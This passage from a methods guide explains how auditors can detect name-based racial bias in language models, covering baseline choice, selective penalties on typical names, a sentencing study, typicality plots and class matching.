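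A rerun is also the better baseline for testing whether a model responds to names at all. If a model rates Keisha differently from Aaliyah, the difference is part of the baseline when auditors use a same-group swap, but it shows up as an effect of the name when they compare against reruns.

Paraphrases suit edits that have no obvious same-group version, such as a change of pronouns. A hospital could also use them to test, before adopting a model, whether a patient's gender changes the model's advice more than irrelevant differences in wording do. The paraphrases would need to reflect how the hospital's own staff vary their wording, and those variations may be much larger than the gender edit.

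If the auditor adds a racial label to a text that didn't mention race, a set of neutral words is a better control than a paraphrase, because the words go in the same place in the sentence as the label. If the auditor is comparing two racial labels, the control can be a swap between terms for the same group, such as "Black" and "African American". This is the closest equivalent of a same-group name swap, although these terms, like names, have their own associations.

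## When differences between same-group names are themselves discriminatory

A same-group baseline treats any difference between a model's responses to Keisha and Aaliyah as background variation. That is a mistake if the model penalizes only the names it associates most strongly with a group. Such a penalty creates a gap between groups, but it also increases the variation within the penalized group. Because the auditor judges the size of the gap against that variation, the discrimination can be harder to detect.

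### How a penalty on some names inflates the baseline

Suppose a model gives every applicant with a White name 70 points. It gives half the names in the Black pool 70 as well, but takes 6 points off the other half, the names it most strongly associates with Black people. The Black names average 67, so the gap between the groups is 3 points. Each Black name scores 3 points above or below that average, so the pool's standard deviation is also 3, and all of that variation comes from the penalty.

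The table compares this model with one that takes 3 points off every Black name. The average changes assume ten names per pool.

| | Every Black name loses 3 points | Half the Black names lose 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation among Black names | 0 | 3 |
| Average change, one Black name to another | 0 | 3.3 |
| Average change, White name to Black name | 3 | 3 |
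| One-sided shuffle p-value, 4 names per pool | 0.014 | 0.21 |
| One-sided shuffle p-value, 10 names per pool | 0.000005 | 0.016 |

With the selective penalty, swapping one Black name for another changes the score more, on average, than swapping a White name for a Black one. An auditor who compared only the size of these changes would find no sign of a response to race, although half the Black applicants lose 6 points. Label shuffling can still detect the penalty, but it needs more than four names per pool, because with four, 15 of the 70 possible relabellings put both low-scoring names in the Black pool, as the real labels do.

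Names also vary for harmless reasons. If that variation has a standard deviation of 3 points in both pools, as in the earlier calculations, the selective penalty raises the standard deviation for Black names to 4.2. An audit then needs about 24 names per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point gap, compared with 16 for the uniform penalty.

The problem gets worse as the penalty becomes more concentrated. For the same average gap, each affected applicant loses more points, and the gap is harder to detect by comparing averages. If a share q of the names lose c points each, the gap is qc and the penalty creates a standard deviation of c√(q(1 − q)). The ratio of the gap to that standard deviation is √(q/(1 − q)), which is 1 when the model penalizes half the names and one-third when it penalizes a tenth. A model that takes 30 points off one Black name in ten also produces a 3-point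 gap, but an auditor would need nearly 90 names per group to detect it.

The auditor could keep this penalty from inflating the baseline by using only the White pool. But models may respond less consistently to rare names than to common ones, so a baseline from common White names can be too low. For the same reason, a wider spread among Black names may indicate discrimination but doesn't prove it.

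### Prison sentences for Black men with different first names

The hiring experiments found little sign that employers treat names of the same race differently, but a study of criminal sentencing did find a difference. Kenthirarajah, Camp and colleagues (2023), in *Does “Jamal” Receive a Harsher Sentence Than “James”?*, randomly sampled 296 Black men sentenced in Florida between 1998 and 2006 at ages 18 to 24. White Americans recruited online rated how stereotypically Black and how stereotypically White each first name was, and the difference between the two ratings was the name's score. The researchers tested whether this score predicted sentence length after adjusting for the number and severity of each man's current and past offenses.

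Men with more typically Black names received longer sentences (p = 0.03). For a man with an average record, having a name one standard deviation above the mean typicality score, such as Lionel, rather than one standard deviation below it, such as Jesse, added about 409 days. Raters also thought others would be more likely to associate the more typically Black names with a violent criminal (correlation of 0.93).

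The size of the effect is much less certain than the paper's 95% interval of 394 to 424 days suggests. The underlying coefficient is 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. Scaling the days in proportion gives a range from about 45 days to two years. Without the adjustment for offenses, the association was about as large but not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The researchers argue that the adjustment only removed noise, and they found no sign that men with more typically Black names faced more serious charges or had worse records.

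Parents don't choose names at random, so the men could still have differed in ways that the records don't show. Kenthirarajah and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 196 online participants each recommended sentences for ten cases from a set of 70 real ones. Every file described the defendant as African American. The researchers randomly gave each defendant one of the 35 most typically Black first names from the Florida sample or one of the 34 most typically White ones. Participants recommended 54.2% of the maximum sentence for the Black names and 52.0% for the White names (p = 0.01). The participants were not judges and saw far less than a court would, but only the name can explain the difference.

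This experiment is in effect a same-group swap. An auditor who put all 69 names in one pool for Black men would count the 2.2-point difference as part of the baseline.

The researchers also suggest that this bias accounts for the wider racial disparity. They added 105 White men to the analysis and found that Black men received longer sentences for similar records, with a coefficient of 0.16 (p = 0.05). After they adjusted for the name score, the coefficient fell to 0.11 and was no longer significant (p = 0.16). They conclude that Black men with more typically Black names drive the disparity. But about two-thirds of the coefficient remains, and the change in p-value is weak evidence that names explain the other third.

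### What names convey and whether models act on it

A model can treat names of the same group differently only if it interprets them differently, as people do. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names, and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of them. The ratings of these characteristics varied widely even among names of the same race and gender.

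Names convey social class, among other things. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) surveyed 11,530 people about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents expected people with White and Asian names to have the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then Hispanic names. Perceived class also varied within each group. In the survey with the most names, respondents placed a few Black names above the middle class and a few White names below it, though they ranked most of the White names above most of the Black ones.

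Names can also suggest foreignness. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues warn in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* that names may signal citizenship as well as income and education.

But what a model associates with a name may not affect its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with thirty Chilean surnames: ten associated with the elite of Santiago, ten common and ten rare. The rare surnames were there to check that models weren't just reacting to unusual names. Each of eight models divided 100 probability points among possible universities and types of school for a person with a given surname. In separate prompts, the models scored applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the name.

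The table shows how much higher elite surnames scored than common ones. An effect counts as negligible if an equivalence test shows that it is within 0.10 standard deviations of zero.

| Model | High-status probability (points) | Decision score (standard deviations) | Shown to be negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
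| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.034 | No |

Gemini and Claude associated elite surnames with high status most strongly, but the surnames barely affected their decisions, so an auditor who treated the association as evidence of discrimination would have been wrong about both models.

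The title's broader claim, that association doesn't reliably predict decisions, has less support. The correlation across the eight models was 0.20, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Nearly all the decision effects were also close to zero, which left little for the associations to predict. Most of the applications came with explicit scoring weights, which leave little room for a surname to affect the decision. When Abdullah X removed the weights, no difference between elite and common surnames remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Abdullah X planned repeated runs but skipped them because the study had exceeded its budget of $6.75, so there is no measure of rerun noise.

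This means that an auditor dealing with the masking problem has to examine the model's decisions, and can't assume that variation among same-group names is harmful just because the model associates those names with particular traits.

### Plotting outcomes against the strength of the signal

The auditor can record how strongly each name signals the group and plot each name's average outcome against that rating. The points should show no trend if the variation among names is harmless, whereas outcomes fall as the rating rises if the model penalizes the names most typical of the group.

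This comparison can reveal the selective penalty better than the group gap does. Suppose the five most typical of ten Black names each lose 6 points, and scores also vary between names for other reasons with a standard deviation of 3. The expected difference between the two halves is 6 points, more than three times its standard error of 1.9. The expected gap between the Black and White pools is 3 points, less than twice its standard error of 1.6. This advantage depends on good typicality ratings, however. If the ratings put one name from each half in the wrong half, the expected difference between the halves falls to 3.6 points.

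A trend doesn't show that race is the cause, because ratings of different traits are correlated. In the sentencing study, names that people rated as more typically Black also seemed more unusual (a correlation of 0.77) and lower in class (−0.52). Kenthirarajah and colleagues added each rating to their analysis, but neither explained the longer sentences. The coefficient for the name score rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with uniqueness included and to 0.13 with class. An auditor of language models would also need to adjust for name frequency and token length.

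The pool also needs names with a range of ratings. Many auditors choose only the most distinctive names, to make sure that the model recognizes the group. For example, the 2026 audit *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* scored each name by its closeness to phrases such as "Black American community" in a language model's internal representation, minus its closeness to the next most similar group. It kept the 20 highest-scoring men's names and the 20 highest-scoring women's names for each of five groups.

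In the invented example, this selection would leave only the penalized names. The gap would double to 6 points and the extra variation would disappear, so the auditor could easily detect the bias. But the result would overstate the average loss among all Black applicants, and it couldn't show that the penalty depends on how typical the name is.

Some audits have neither ratings nor enough names for a plot. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests how models judge start-up founders, uses three names for each combination of gender and origin and repeats every version of the profile 25 times. ChatGPT generated the names, and the paper acknowledges that nobody checked which gender or origin they convey. Auditors can take ratings for many names from published datasets such as Elder and Hayes's. Because a name may convey different things in different places, Van Oosten and colleagues' (2026)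 data on how people in nine European countries perceive 1,078 names are also useful. Human ratings may not match what a model infers, so the auditor can also ask the model, in a separate session, what it infers from each name.

Even without ratings, an auditor can publish the result for every name so others can look for patterns later. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of language models' economic decisions, does this for the 36 first names from the Boston and Chicago hiring experiment. It presented six models with users who had these names, measured how impatient the models' choices were for each name, and plotted the 36 scores with colors for race and gender. No model showed a significant racial difference. In Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scores averaged 13.0% for women's names and 12.3% for men's names, a small but significant difference.

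Bhetwal and colleagues ranked names by how often a model chose them and plotted how White, popular and old the names at each rank tended to be. But their plots combine all racial groups, so a trend could come from differences between groups, within them, or both. Detecting a penalty on a group's most typical names would require a separate plot for each group.

### Whether to match names on social class

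Another possible reply to the objection is to match the name pools on perceived class, which removes one source of variation among names. Researchers disagree about whether matching also removes part of what the audit should measure. Crabtree and colleagues describe both positions and endorse neither as a general rule.

On one view, the class signal is a flaw in the test. An auditor who wants to know whether a model responds to race should compare Black and White names that suggest the same class, because otherwise a model that penalizes poor applicants of every race will appear to penalize Black applicants for their race. Gaddis (2023), in *Signaling Class*, calls unintended signals in names a severe problem for experiments on bias. Matching names by class also helps a developer decide what to fix, since a response to class may need a different remedy from a response to race.

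The opposing view is that assuming a Black applicant is poor is one of the ways racial discrimination works. If a model rejects Latoya because it infers a poor background from a Black name, race caused the rejection, and matching names on class hides that effect. Statisticians call this *post-treatment bias*, where adjusting for a consequence of the treatment removes part of the treatment's effect from the estimate.

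In a survey that supports this concern, Crabtree and colleagues told 1,858 people that a named person had a high school diploma, a state university degree or an Ivy League degree. Respondents placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names who had the same qualification. The difference was much smaller for Ivy League graduates but still significant. People therefore seem to infer class partly from race, although the particular names used could also have signaled class.

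Matching can also remove the names the auditor most needs to test. Suppose the five penalized names in the invented pool also suggest the lowest social class. No White name in the audit suggests a class that low, so matching discards all five and the gap falls from 3 points to zero. The auditor could truthfully report that the model treats class-matched names alike, even though half the Black names still lose 6 points. The correlation of −0.52 in the sentencing study suggests that matching on class would often discard typically Black names, though not all of them.

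An auditor can report the gap both with and without matching. If the two gaps differ, the auditor can vary class separately by submitting every name twice, once with a file that describes a poor family and once with a file that describes a wealthy one. If typically Black names are still penalized when the file describes a wealthy family, the penalty is harder to attribute to assumptions about poverty. The file has to state the family background explicitly, because people in the survey placed Black names in a lower class even when the names were paired with a state university degree.
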